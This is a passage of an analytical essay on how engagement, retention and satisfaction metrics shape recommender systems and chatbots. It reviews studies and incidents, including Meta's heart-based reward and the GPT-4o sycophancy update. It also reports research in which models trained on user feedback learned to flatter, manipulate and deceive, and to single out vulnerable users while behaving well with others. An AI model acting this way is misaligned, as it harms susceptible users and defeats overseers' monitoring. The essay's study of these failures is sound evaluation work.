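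The model divides the user into two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive, and if an item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next item without deciding anything. "System 2" thinks ahead. It decides whether to visit the platform, and whether to continue when system 1 isn't interested. Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
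- W is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the same time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 is still interested.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to system 1, which the paper calls its "moreishness".

System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. The user then keeps going until an item fails to appeal to system 1. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs the user W. Therefore:

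items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, system 2 doesn't visit. Suppose v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so the user wants five items per visit. The table shows what happens if the platform chooses increasingly moreish content.

| Moreishness p | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
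| 0.67 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 0.71 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A team that judged A/B tests by items per visit would approve every step up to 7.5, where a visit gives the user no benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the content that maximizes engagement gives the user zero benefit. With one more step in the same direction, the user quits "cold turkey", immediately after a period of record engagement.

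A rise in engagement can also mean that users are better served. If the platform had found content that kept system 2 interested for seven items, with p = 0, visits would again average seven items, but the benefit would be 3.5 instead of 0.5. We can't distinguish these cases by the average length of a visit.

Maximizing engagement can serve users badly even when they have no problem with self-control. The paper shows that when the most engaging content isn't the most beneficial, either it is more moreish, or it holds system 2's interest for longer while giving less value per item. An example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. But if nothing in the catalogue is very moreish and all of it has about the same value per item, maximizing engagement is close to the best policy.

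To investigate which situation it is in, a firm could ask people how long they had meant to stay. In the example, the answer would be five items, however long they actually stayed. The firm could also insert suggested breaks, since people who leave at a break were probably staying on impulse. If satisfaction after a visit rises and then falls as visits get longer, Kleinberg and colleagues would infer that the content is valuable but moreish.

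The model assumes that system 2 is right about what is good for the user, which is a value judgment. Someone who plans an evening of lectures but watches comedy instead may have been wrong about what would be good for them when they made the plan.

### The case for retention

Retention is arguably the best measure that relies on use alone. People can leave, so a misleading thumbnail that wins a click today may lose visits next month. Coming back also takes time on another day, after the original impulse has passed. A firm can easily get more clicks by enlarging a button, but tricking people into returning for weeks is harder. Retention can also reflect benefits that surveys don't cover.

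The model supports part of this defence. Suppose users have different alternatives, with W spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5.

| Moreishness p | Items per visit | Share of people who visit | Items per person, counting those who stay away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100% | 5 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 75% | 4.5 |
| 0.67 | 7 | 57% | 4 |

The product seems to be improving if we look at the length of visits, but we can see from the number of visitors that something is wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore recommend looking at both.

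There is also good evidence that retention contains information that clicks lack. Maystre and colleagues tested a "stickiness" model like the one described earlier on podcasts that Spotify listeners had never tried. For 63 percent of users, the model chose a different podcast than a method based only on the chance of a first listen. Among those users, it raised the listening time attributable to the recommendation by 81 percent. The test shows that the podcast people are most likely to start is often not the one they will keep listening to. It doesn't show that people listened more overall or were better off, because the extra time may have replaced other listening.

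### What a return visit leaves open

Even in the model, a user's return shows only that a visit is worth more than staying away. The user with W = 1 keeps visiting while the benefit falls from 2.5 to 0. Retention is therefore better at detecting a product people would rather be without than at measuring how much good a product does.

The model also assumes that people estimate the value of a visit correctly and that system 2 decides whether to make it. Habit undermines both assumptions. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gave people temporary incentives to use social media less. Participants still used it less after the incentives ended, which suggests that some of their earlier use was habit. People also cut their use substantially when they could limit their own future screen time, which suggests a problem of self-control. *Digital Addiction* estimates that self-control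 problems cause 31 percent of social media use. That figure depends on the paper's economic model, but the behaviour is hard to explain if people return only because a visit is worth it.

A lack of alternatives is a subtler problem. Suppose a product gradually displaces the other things a user might do, so that W falls from 1 to 0.8. With p = 0, the benefit of a visit relative to the alternative rises from 2.5 to 3.5 because the user's other options have become worse, even though the product hasn't improved. The user's friends may have moved to the same platform, or a student who relies on a chatbot may no longer be able to write an essay without it. Retention would rise in either case.

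Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, gives another reason to doubt that freedom to leave protects users. People can't see how a developer trains or revises an assistant, so they may not know when they have reason to leave. Over time they also invest conversation history, personal information and emotion in it. Lange argues that a developer who invites this kind of reliance owes users loyalty, as a trustee does, and that optimizing the assistant for engagement, retention or satisfaction can conflict with that duty even if no user is harmed. This is therefore a strong argument about what firms owe their users, but not evidence that retention is a misleading measure of whether users are served in any particular case.

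Users' strategies also make retention harder to interpret. Someone may open a feed to keep it trained, or stay away to protect their tastes. And a person who leaves a job-search chatbot may have found a job. A fall in retention is thus a reason to investigate, and a rise by itself says little about benefit. (The next section considers one chatbot company's defence of the measure.)

### What surveys can detect

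Surveys can show when people's opinion of content differs from how much they engage with it. Cunningham and colleagues cite Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 observation that people engage more with content that comes close to breaking the platform's rules, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used surveys about individual items in their ranking. In a 15-day test at Facebook, adding to the ranking a prediction of whether users would say a political post was "worth your time" reduced views of misinformation by 12 percent.

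Predicted survey answers are a much weaker measure than the surveys themselves. One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so they explained only about 4 percent of the variation. A ranking that maximizes predicted satisfaction may therefore favor items whose satisfaction the model overestimates.

The wording of survey questions also matters. Participants found that people answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make "people" angry. On five-point scales, it is hard to get answers other than 4 or 5. Firms can also choose wording that supports what they already intend to do. According to former employees, Facebook chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation.

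Broader questions come closer to measuring user benefit but rarely detect a change, and one platform has said that "a narrow scope works". When Facebook began to favour "meaningful social interactions" in 2018, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5 percent. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general wellbeing between users with the new ranking and a six-month holdout group. Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2 percent, but detected no effect on wellbeing.

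For comparison with these null results, one experiment measured the effects of giving up Facebook altogether. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues randomly assigned people to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Deactivation raised subjective wellbeing by about 0.09 standard deviations. It also reduced political polarization, but left people knowing less about the news. After the experiment, they used Facebook less and valued it less.

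A survey needs about 16/d² answers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations. That is about 2,000 for the effect of leaving Facebook, which was 0.09. A ranking change with a tenth of that effect would need about 200,000, so wellbeing can't be the deciding measure in most tests of single changes. Facebook's survey was unusually informative and, if its two groups were of equal size, would probably have detected a difference of 0.02. But an average can hide harm to a minority, such as people with eating disorders who see many diet videos.

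### Liking, wanting and wellbeing in chatbot trials

Trials that follow chatbot users for weeks can show how much these measures differ when applied to the same versions of a chatbot. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative of these trials, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They made five versions of a language model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm, by adjusting its internal activations. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had personal experiences.

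The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to the versions and asked them to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomized whether people discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the chatbot could access earlier conversations. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones. Points are on a 100-point scale, SD stands for standard deviation, and the brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals where the paper reports them.

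| Measure | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging it was, first session | +11 points |
| How engaging it was, 20th session | +4 points |
| How helpful it was, all sessions | +0.2 points (−1.9 to 2.3) |
| Mood just after a conversation | +2.5 points (1.4 to 3.7) |
| Sadness when conversations end | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 points (3.2 to 8.5) |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD (−0.05 to 0.05) |
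| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10) |

A firm choosing between these versions on first-session ratings would pick a warm one, though helpfulness and health would give it no reason to. Similarly, people initially found the chatbot more engaging when they discussed personal matters, but after four weeks their emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations worse than that of people who discussed politics (95 percent interval, 0.01 to 0.11).

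Kirk and colleagues conclude that people came to want the warm chatbots more while liking them less. The decline in liking is well supported, but the evidence that people wanted the chatbots more is weaker. The researchers measured wanting mainly by how sad people felt when conversations ended, and most of the increase came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access.

They also report that 23 percent of participants showed "signals of dependency formation", meaning that their wanting rose while their liking fell. But a quarter of people would fit this description by chance if the two trends were random and unrelated. The randomized comparison is more informative. The warm versions put about 4 percentage points more people in this group than the cold ones (p = 0.025, one-sided).

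The trial compares versions of a chatbot with each other, so it can't show whether using any of them is better than using none. The researchers also recruited 1,506 other people who had only one conversation, but they didn't assign people to the two studies at random. A control group without a chatbot would answer the question. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who chatted with the companion chatbot Replika for three weeks with people who spent the same period doing an activity that didn't involve AI.

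Researchers can also measure harmful use separately from heavy use, whereas both would count as success if they measured only retention. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports the four-week experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI mentioned earlier. The experiment followed 981 people and measured the time they spent with a chatbot, their emotional dependence on it and their "problematic use", defined as compulsive use that damages other parts of life.

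Effects over a year are harder to establish. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and found that sustained use predicted lower wellbeing, through less contact with other people. These users chose the service themselves, so people whose social lives were already getting worse may have turned to it. Only 439 answered the second survey, about a year later. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction is only as good as its assumptions about who drops out. Their analysis included 108 people who had stopped using chatbots, whom a firm would have missed if it surveyed only its current users.

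### When the product changes what people want

Someone who wants AI companionship more after four weeks of use may judge the product differently than they would have at the start. Carroll and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on influenceable reward functions, give the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to order fast food. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health, because that would satisfy her more than reminding her of them. Alice would end up content with a result that would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

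The paper extends the usual mathematical model of sequential decisions, in which a system collects a reward at each step. In the extended model, the reward for an action also depends on θ, the person's "cognitive state", which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, so to add up rewards over time, a designer has to choose which θ should evaluate each step. A case is "normatively ambiguous" if no course of action is best according to every θ that the person could come to have.

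Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | Rewards making the user easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The user's at the end, about everything that happened | Ignores earlier objections, so successful manipulation counts as success |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Locks in early preferences |
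| Natural-shifts reward | The user's as it would have developed without the system | Gives up on improvements that only the system could bring about |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each moment, but the system may not alter how preferences develop | Often permits nothing except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The user's now, about the next step only | Still favours clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
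| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences that the user could come to have | Often permits nothing except inaction |

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" proposes ParetoUD. A policy passes only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reachable θ. Among the policies that pass, the designer picks one that can't be improved under one θ without making it worse under another. In the earlier example of Bob, who comes to like conspiracy theories only after the system shows them to him, only inaction passes.

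A system judged by the user's initial preferences gains nothing from changing them, but it can still change them as a side effect. It can also leave the user unhappy by satisfying them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his initial preference makes him a poet and keeps him one, however miserable he becomes.

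As the section on the development cycle explained, changing the horizon doesn't solve the problem either, and no horizon determines which version of Alice is right.

The later self has the advantage of experience. A student may be glad that a tutor ignored her early dislike of algebra, and someone who starts therapy endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought may come to reject them. But a system can also win people's approval by changing their standards. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the usual method of training chatbots on human ratings resembles the final-reward objective, because people judge a reply after it has had the chance to flatter or persuade them. They also show that changing the story in an example, but none of its numbers, can make the influence seem good instead of bad. Preferences before and after a change therefore can't always settle whether it was legitimate, because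 that also depends on how the change came about.

The examples may seem artificial, and the paper describes them as simple, but a single counterexample is enough to show that an objective can fail. The examples don't show how often the problem arises, though, and someone evaluating a spreadsheet assistant may never encounter it.

Another objection is that ParetoUD lets any preference a person could be brought to hold, however strange, block a change. A less strict rule would consult only the preferences that users had before a test and those they developed during it. This rule would permit more changes, but it wouldn't guarantee that no possible self is worse off. The framework also needs a clear definition of "doing nothing", which the paper acknowledges is hard to give in practice. A holdout group is a rough substitute if its members don't use the product at all, and a poorer one if they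 use an older version.

An evaluator can ask people at the start what they want from a product, ask them months later whether they got it, and show members of the holdout what the product did for its users and ask their opinion. If all three judgements agree, the evaluator doesn't have to decide whose counts. Averaging them when they disagree would hide the disagreement, which is the most important result. It would then help to ask users whether they approve of how the product changed them. Carroll and colleagues say their framework can't directly express this kind of preference.

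### Keeping one measure out of launch decisions

Selecting versions by their score on a measure also favours those that exploit its flaws, as in the earlier example of notifications timed to raise day-7 activity. Many firms use what Sigerson and colleagues call an overall evaluation criterion, a single metric used to decide whether a version succeeded. If a firm puts every measure of benefit into that metric, it has no independent measure left to check the result. This suggests that firms should keep at least one measure of benefit out of launch decisions.

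A simple model shows the rule's effect. Suppose each version has a true benefit b and scores b + g on the launch metric and b + h on an audit measure, where g and h are errors. Let b, g and h be independent and normally distributed, with means of zero and standard deviations of 1, 2 and 1 respectively. The firm tests 20 versions and launches the one with the highest score on the launch metric. The table gives the winner's expected scores.

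| The firm selects on | Launch metric | Audit measure | True benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch metric only | 4.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Sum of both | 3.7 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Audit measure only | 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

When the firm selects changes using only the launch metric, that metric overstates their benefit fivefold, while the audit measure is right on average. Once the firm uses the audit measure to select changes, that measure also overstates their benefit.

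But the table also shows that the rule reduces the true benefit, from 1.3 when the firm uses its better measure in the decision to 0.8 when it keeps that measure out. Keeping the only good measure out of decisions would therefore be a mistake. A firm does better to select on one good measure and audit with another whose errors have different causes. For example, a video service might use satisfaction surveys to decide what to launch and check its users' sleep separately.

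The rule requires the errors to be independent, and it is most likely to fail because they aren't. Suppose g is the effect of flattery, and flattery also raises the audit measure by half as much. If the firm selects on the launch metric, the audit measure then shows an average benefit of 2.5 when the true figure is still 0.8. A survey can't be used to audit thumbs-up ratings if flattery improves both. Task results that someone else checks, or a comparison of how well people manage without the product, would be harder to influence with flattery.

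The audit measure has to stay out of team goals as well as the ranking formula. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four places where firms use metrics: the ranking itself, launch decisions, team goals over six to twelve months, and company-wide goals. A team that has to improve the audit measure by December will choose projects that do so, so the measure should preferably be controlled by people whose pay doesn't depend on it.

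An audit is also pointless if nobody can act on a bad result, but a firm that withdraws every version that fails the audit is again selecting on it. A reasonable compromise is to audit the combined effect of a year's launches against a holdout. If the audit result conflicts with the launch metric, the firm repairs the metric and uses a fresh measure for the next audit. Auditing a whole year at once also requires smaller samples, since detecting a combined effect of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,400 answers per group. The drawback is that a harmful version may run for months before anyone notices. If the audit shows serious harm, the firm should act on it immediately and accept that the measure is no longer independent.

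## Assessing chatbots and assistants tuned on user behaviour

The makers of four products have published enough about their development cycles for outsiders to ask what each cycle selects for and what its tests miss. The products differ mainly in which user behaviour their makers reward. Meta rewarded a heart on a single reply, OpenAI a thumbs-up and apparently a return visit, and Slingshot a return the next day, while Cursor rewarded code that programmers kept.

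### Hearts on Meta's assistant

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, though only about 0.1 percent of replies get one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used these hearts to train the chatbot. The researchers collected a million past replies, a tenth of them with hearts, and trained a *reward model* to estimate how likely a reply is to get a heart. They then trained the chatbot to write replies that score well on this model and on two others, for helpfulness and safety.

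Hearts were chosen partly because they predict retention. Among new users, those whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8 percent higher odds of being active on days 8 to 14, compared with 5 percent for thumbs-up. The regression controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but someone who gives hearts freely probably already liked the chatbot.

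The link also matters less than it seems, because 10 percentage points is a hundred times the usual rate of hearts. The strongest version in Meta's live test raised that rate from 0.100 to 0.128 percent. If the regression counted hearts as a share of all replies, and hearts fully caused people to return, that increase would raise the odds of returning by about 0.02 percent.

The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average score it gave each version on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live A/B tests. With only ten versions, the 95 percent interval is roughly 0.80 to 0.99. Han and colleagues conclude that Meta could use the score, alongside other checks, to block versions that users would like less. But Meta had not trained any of the ten versions to earn hearts, and a surrogate measure is most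 likely to fail once someone optimizes for it.

The researchers then trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three. Each version answered at least a million prompts in the live test.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts (95% interval) | – | +9.7% (0.7 to 18.7) | +28% (18.7 to 37.4) |
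| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The predictor's scores matched the live results reasonably well. Its average score rose by 18 and 33 percent for the two trained versions, and both figures lie inside the intervals for the live results. But those intervals are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if every prompt were independent, when one person can send many. If the true standard error were a tenth larger than reported, the moderate version's gain would no longer be significant at the 5 percent level.

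The paper reports the loss of helpfulness as 4 percent for the moderate version and 16 percent for the aggressive one. These percentages mean little, because the zero point of such a score is arbitrary. Meta trained the helpfulness model on pairs of replies, so that the difference between two scores is the log odds that an annotator prefers one reply to the other. If the published averages keep that scale, the aggressive version's drop of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56 percent of the time. That is a noticeable loss, but smaller than readers might infer from "16 percent".

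The most obvious fault is that the aggressive version learned to end conversations for no reason, sometimes saying goodbye turn after turn to someone who had typed gibberish. People often give a heart to close a conversation, and past messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

But the goodbyes explain little of the 28 percent gain in hearts. If "bye" doubles the chance of a heart, using it in an extra 2.1 percent of replies raises the rate of hearts by only about 2 percent. Most of the rest presumably comes from a more cheerful and "bubbly" tone, the change that Han and colleagues found most visible. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Extra warmth is harder for a reviewer to spot in a transcript than a misplaced goodbye, because it looks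 like good service in any single reply.

Han and colleagues suggest rewarding heart reactions only for replies that already score well on helpfulness. This would probably stop the goodbyes, but it would do less to prevent attachment from growing slowly, because a warm reply can also be helpful. The live results cover only hearts, not retention, even though retention was the reason for choosing hearts. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, much of the warm versions' initial appeal wore off, and the number of hearts might fall in the same way.

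### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's two accounts of its sycophantic update give different diagnoses. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days of the update, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT evolves over time. The longer account that followed put more weight on how several changes had combined. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

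Testing each change separately can't reveal a problem that appears only when the changes are combined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main reward penalizes a flattering reply by 3 points, and that each of three changes adds 1.2 points in its favour. The flattering reply would score 1.8 points below a reply without flattery after any one change, 0.6 below after any two, and 0.6 above after all three.

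OpenAI tested the combined model before launch, and both the offline evaluations and the A/B tests looked good. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy, and it decided to launch because users had responded well. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about a day.

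Neither account mentions return visits as a reason for the launch, but New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries examined their role in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The article, as reprinted in Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reports that the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025, and that engineers built many candidate versions of the update. One of them, known internally as "HH", did best in A/B tests because its users came back more often, according to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. The team responsible for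 the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it.

This is consistent with OpenAI's accounts, since the company lists patterns of use among the things it looks at in A/B tests. If the reporting is right, HH won on retention, so using longer-term metrics such as retention may not fix the problem OpenAI first diagnosed, which was that its feedback had been too short-term. In a longer test, users might have tired of the flattery or might equally have grown fonder of it, and people whose delusions the chatbot confirms have a strong reason to keep using it.

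The A/B test missed the fault because it lacked a measure that gets worse when the model flatters people, not because it was too short. OpenAI recognized the fault within two days of the full launch. The testers had supplied a rough measure of this kind, but the company overruled them.

OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its launch process, given more weight to hands-on testing and planned an optional early-access phase in which volunteers report problems. It has also promised to block launches on the basis of qualitative evidence. This is the most important change, because a test for sycophancy can only detect a fault that someone has already identified. The volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts, who may be slower than others to object to a flattering model.

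In August 2025, OpenAI announced that it had changed how it uses feedback but still tracks whether people return. It added that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked, and it began suggesting breaks during long sessions. OpenAI could learn from these reminders by showing them in a random half of long sessions. If many people stop when they see one, they had probably been continuing on impulse, in the way Kleinberg and colleagues describe.

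### When only a few users are susceptible

People noticed the GPT-4o update quickly because the model flattered so many users. A system that flattered only users susceptible to flattery would be much harder to catch. Some months earlier, Williams and Carroll (2024) had shown in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training can produce this kind of selective behaviour. They trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. When only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognize those users and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

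A firm could miss this if few users are vulnerable. Suppose that manipulation lowers vulnerable users' measured wellbeing by a full standard deviation and has no effect on anyone else. If 2 percent of users are vulnerable, the average falls by 0.02 standard deviations, and a survey would need about 40,000 answers in each group to detect the change reliably. Reading transcripts isn't much better. A reviewer who reads one conversation from each of 100 randomly chosen users has a 13 percent chance of seeing no vulnerable users, and will probably see no more than three. The training process, by contrast, uses the reward from every conversation, including all those with vulnerable users.

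Williams and Carroll also warn against relying on continued safety training or on language-model judges to filter out bad replies during training, though both seem promising. They simulated the users and chose how susceptible those users were, so their results can't show how common such targeting is in real products.

Cases from deployed chatbots have since confirmed only part of this. Using real users' feedback as a reward made Meta's chatbot warmer and probably contributed to ChatGPT's sycophancy. Neither firm has reported a model that singled out susceptible people, but some of the conditions for it exist. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, and memory gives a model more information about what each user responds to. The company has also acknowledged rare instances in which GPT-4o failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Anyone assessing these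 systems should therefore ask for results by subgroup, including separate results for people who rate unusually often or use the product unusually heavily.

### Next-day return on a therapy chatbot

Slingshot's chatbot Ash offers mental-health support, so a large share of its users may be vulnerable. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, report how the firm tuned it over eight cycles. Slingshot changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the language model receives before each conversation, and chose between versions by next-day retention. It did not retrain the model, so the incentive to bring people back came entirely from the development cycle.

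Each cycle has four steps:

1. A group of language-model agents searches thousands of recent conversations for patterns that might explain why people do or don't return, checks the most promising ones by counting cases, and writes new prompts to address them.
2. Clinical experts review the prompts and admit between one and three to the test.
3. An A/B test compares these with the current prompt for about 48 hours, with users assigned afresh each time.
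4. The firm excludes any prompt that does worse on automated checks for safety and sycophancy. Of those left, it adopts the one with the largest gain in next-day retention, or keeps the current prompt if none shows a gain.

A run of the agents costs about $66 and takes about an hour, so the live test is the slow part.

The table gives the result for each adopted prompt. The last column corrects for the winner's curse.

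| Cycle | Main change | Measured gain | Chance that it beats the old prompt | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First prompt written by the agents | +5.9% | 88% | +1.6% |
| 2 | Slower emotional pacing in first sessions | +2.5% | 82% | +1.5% |
| 3 | None adopted | – | – | 0 |
| 4 | Pacing, and a ban on jargon | +1.5% | 63% | +1.1% |
| 5 | Honest over agreeable | +5.1% | 98% | +2.6% |
| 6 | Distinctive writing voice | +1.8% | 77% | +1.3% |
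| 7 | More variety between turns | +3.1% | 92% | +1.9% |
| 8 | "Active identity construction" | +6.5% | 98% | +2.5% |

The measured gains compound to 29.4 percent and the corrected gains to 13.2 percent (95 percent interval 4.4 to 22.7). Only cycles 5 and 8 passed the firm's 95 percent threshold on their own.

Even the corrected total is less certain than its interval suggests, because the researchers shrink each result towards the average effect of all 19 candidate prompts (+1.02 percent) rather than towards zero. With a typical measurement error of 3 points and an estimated spread of true effects of 1.9, about 5 of the 13 points come from that average rather than from the adopted prompts' own results.

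That average comes from 19 noisy estimates and has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points. If it is too high, it inflates all seven corrected gains. Allowing for this widens the interval to about 1 to 26 percent. Zhu and colleagues say their interval mildly understates the uncertainty because it treats the fitted average and spread as known, but the understatement is larger than they suggest. A real improvement is still more likely than not.

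The firm's overall next-day retention rose by 13.7 percent over the same period. Zhu and colleagues rightly do not treat this as confirmation, because the app and its users were also changing in other ways.

The selection was probably weak. Choosing the best of two or three candidates with this much noise adds only 0.6 to 0.8 points per cycle to the expected effect, according to the formula in the section on the development cycle. The candidates' average advantage over the current prompt, if it is real, adds about one point. Improvements in the agents' proposals may therefore have mattered more than the A/B tests that chose between them.

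### What the checks caught, and what they could miss

At least once, Ash's safeguards blocked a prompt that a firm choosing on retention alone might have adopted. In cycle 4, a prompt written to shorten replies had an acceptable effect on retention, but 13.8 percent of the messages it produced were sycophantic, compared with 2.7 percent for the current prompt, so the automated check rejected it. Clinical reviewers had already approved the prompt for testing, which suggests that it is hard to predict a model's behaviour from its instructions.

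Optimising for retention did not obviously make Ash more manipulative either. The resulting prompt instructs the model to let users decide how deep a conversation goes, to give practical answers to practical questions, and to drop a subject when someone asks. One of the two clearest gains came from making Ash more honest and less agreeable. This is some of the best evidence that people return to a chatbot that treats them well, although the checks had removed at least one flattering alternative before the firm chose.

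The checks cover single messages, so they can miss a dependence that builds up over weeks. A distinctive writing voice could bring people back because they find the replies clearer or because they grow attached to the character, and two days of data can't separate these explanations. Reassigning users in each cycle offers some protection against selecting for dependence, but it also leaves that dependence unmeasured.

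A lasting holdout would help, but Slingshot has none because its policy forbids keeping people on a prompt that the firm strongly believes is worse. That is a serious reason when users are in distress, but the firm's own figures hardly support that belief in the early cycles. After cycle 1, the corrected estimate left about an 18 percent chance that the new prompt was worse, and the interval for the cumulative gain included zero until cycle 5. Slingshot could therefore have kept a small group on the original prompt for the first four cycles under its policy.

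### Slingshot's case for retention

Zhu and colleagues defend next-day retention on practical grounds. The firm can log it automatically, whereas clinical questionnaires burden users and miss those who stop answering. Symptoms also change too slowly to judge a two-day test by. And enough users have to come back before the firm can produce or measure any longer-term clinical effect. They call retention an "adequate proxy" because heavier use of Ash goes with greater improvement in depression.

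The evidence for that link comes from Wolfe, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Phenotypes for a Sample of 102,684 AI Mental Health Chatbot Users*. They sorted users into five patterns of use, from "early dropouts" (52 percent) to "power users" (1.6 percent). In a subsample of 298 people who answered standard questionnaires at the start and after three weeks, depression fell by 0.51 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.57. In a larger sample of 23,813 users, depression scores predicted by a model fell by 0.54 among power users and by 0.13 among early dropouts.

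This is weaker support than it looks. People often start using a mental-health app when they feel unusually bad, and many would feel better three weeks later anyway. The 298 are fewer than 0.3 percent of users and were all willing to answer twice. Improvement may also cause use, if people who are getting better find it easier to keep up a routine of conversations. The larger sample doesn't solve these problems and adds another, because a model's prediction can change as people learn to talk to Ash differently, even if their depression stays the same. Power users have had the most practice talking to Ash.

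*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) reports an earlier pilot of Ash with 299 people. In one model, heavier use went with more symptoms in the comparison group but fewer among people who were improving, a difference that a single dose-response curve would hide. The researchers formed the groups from the course of people's symptoms, so this can't show that use caused either pattern. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and Karthik V., 2026) looks beyond symptoms to everyday functioning, and also considers inflated self-perception as a possible harm. It too compares the same people before and after four weeks of use, so it can't show what would have happened without Ash.

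A true dose-response effect would show that using Ash more helps people, given the versions they used. It would not justify Slingshot in concluding that a new prompt is better for users because it raises next-day return. The prompt might raise return by making conversations more helpful, or by ending them with something unresolved. Wolfe and colleagues caution against treating the number of sessions as the main measure of engagement, because different aspects of use were associated with different outcomes.

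On the other hand, Slingshot is right that it couldn't test each prompt's effect on depression. Suppose that 30 percent of users return the next day (an invented figure) and that the eight cycles raised this by 13.2 percent, to about 34 percent. Suppose also that each of the 4 extra people in every 100 gained the full difference between power users and early dropouts, 0.41 standard deviations. The average benefit per user would be about 0.016 standard deviations, and detecting it would take about 60,000 questionnaires in each group.

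A more feasible experiment would measure the effect of Ash itself. The firm could offer some newcomers immediate access and others access after a month, direct everyone in urgent need to other help, and give both groups the same questionnaires. If Ash lowers depression by half a standard deviation compared with waiting, about 65 responses per group would be enough to detect the effect. This would test the premise behind the argument for retention, but finding out whether the tuning helped would still require a separate comparison of the first and latest prompts.

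### Cursor's coding model and the question of task success

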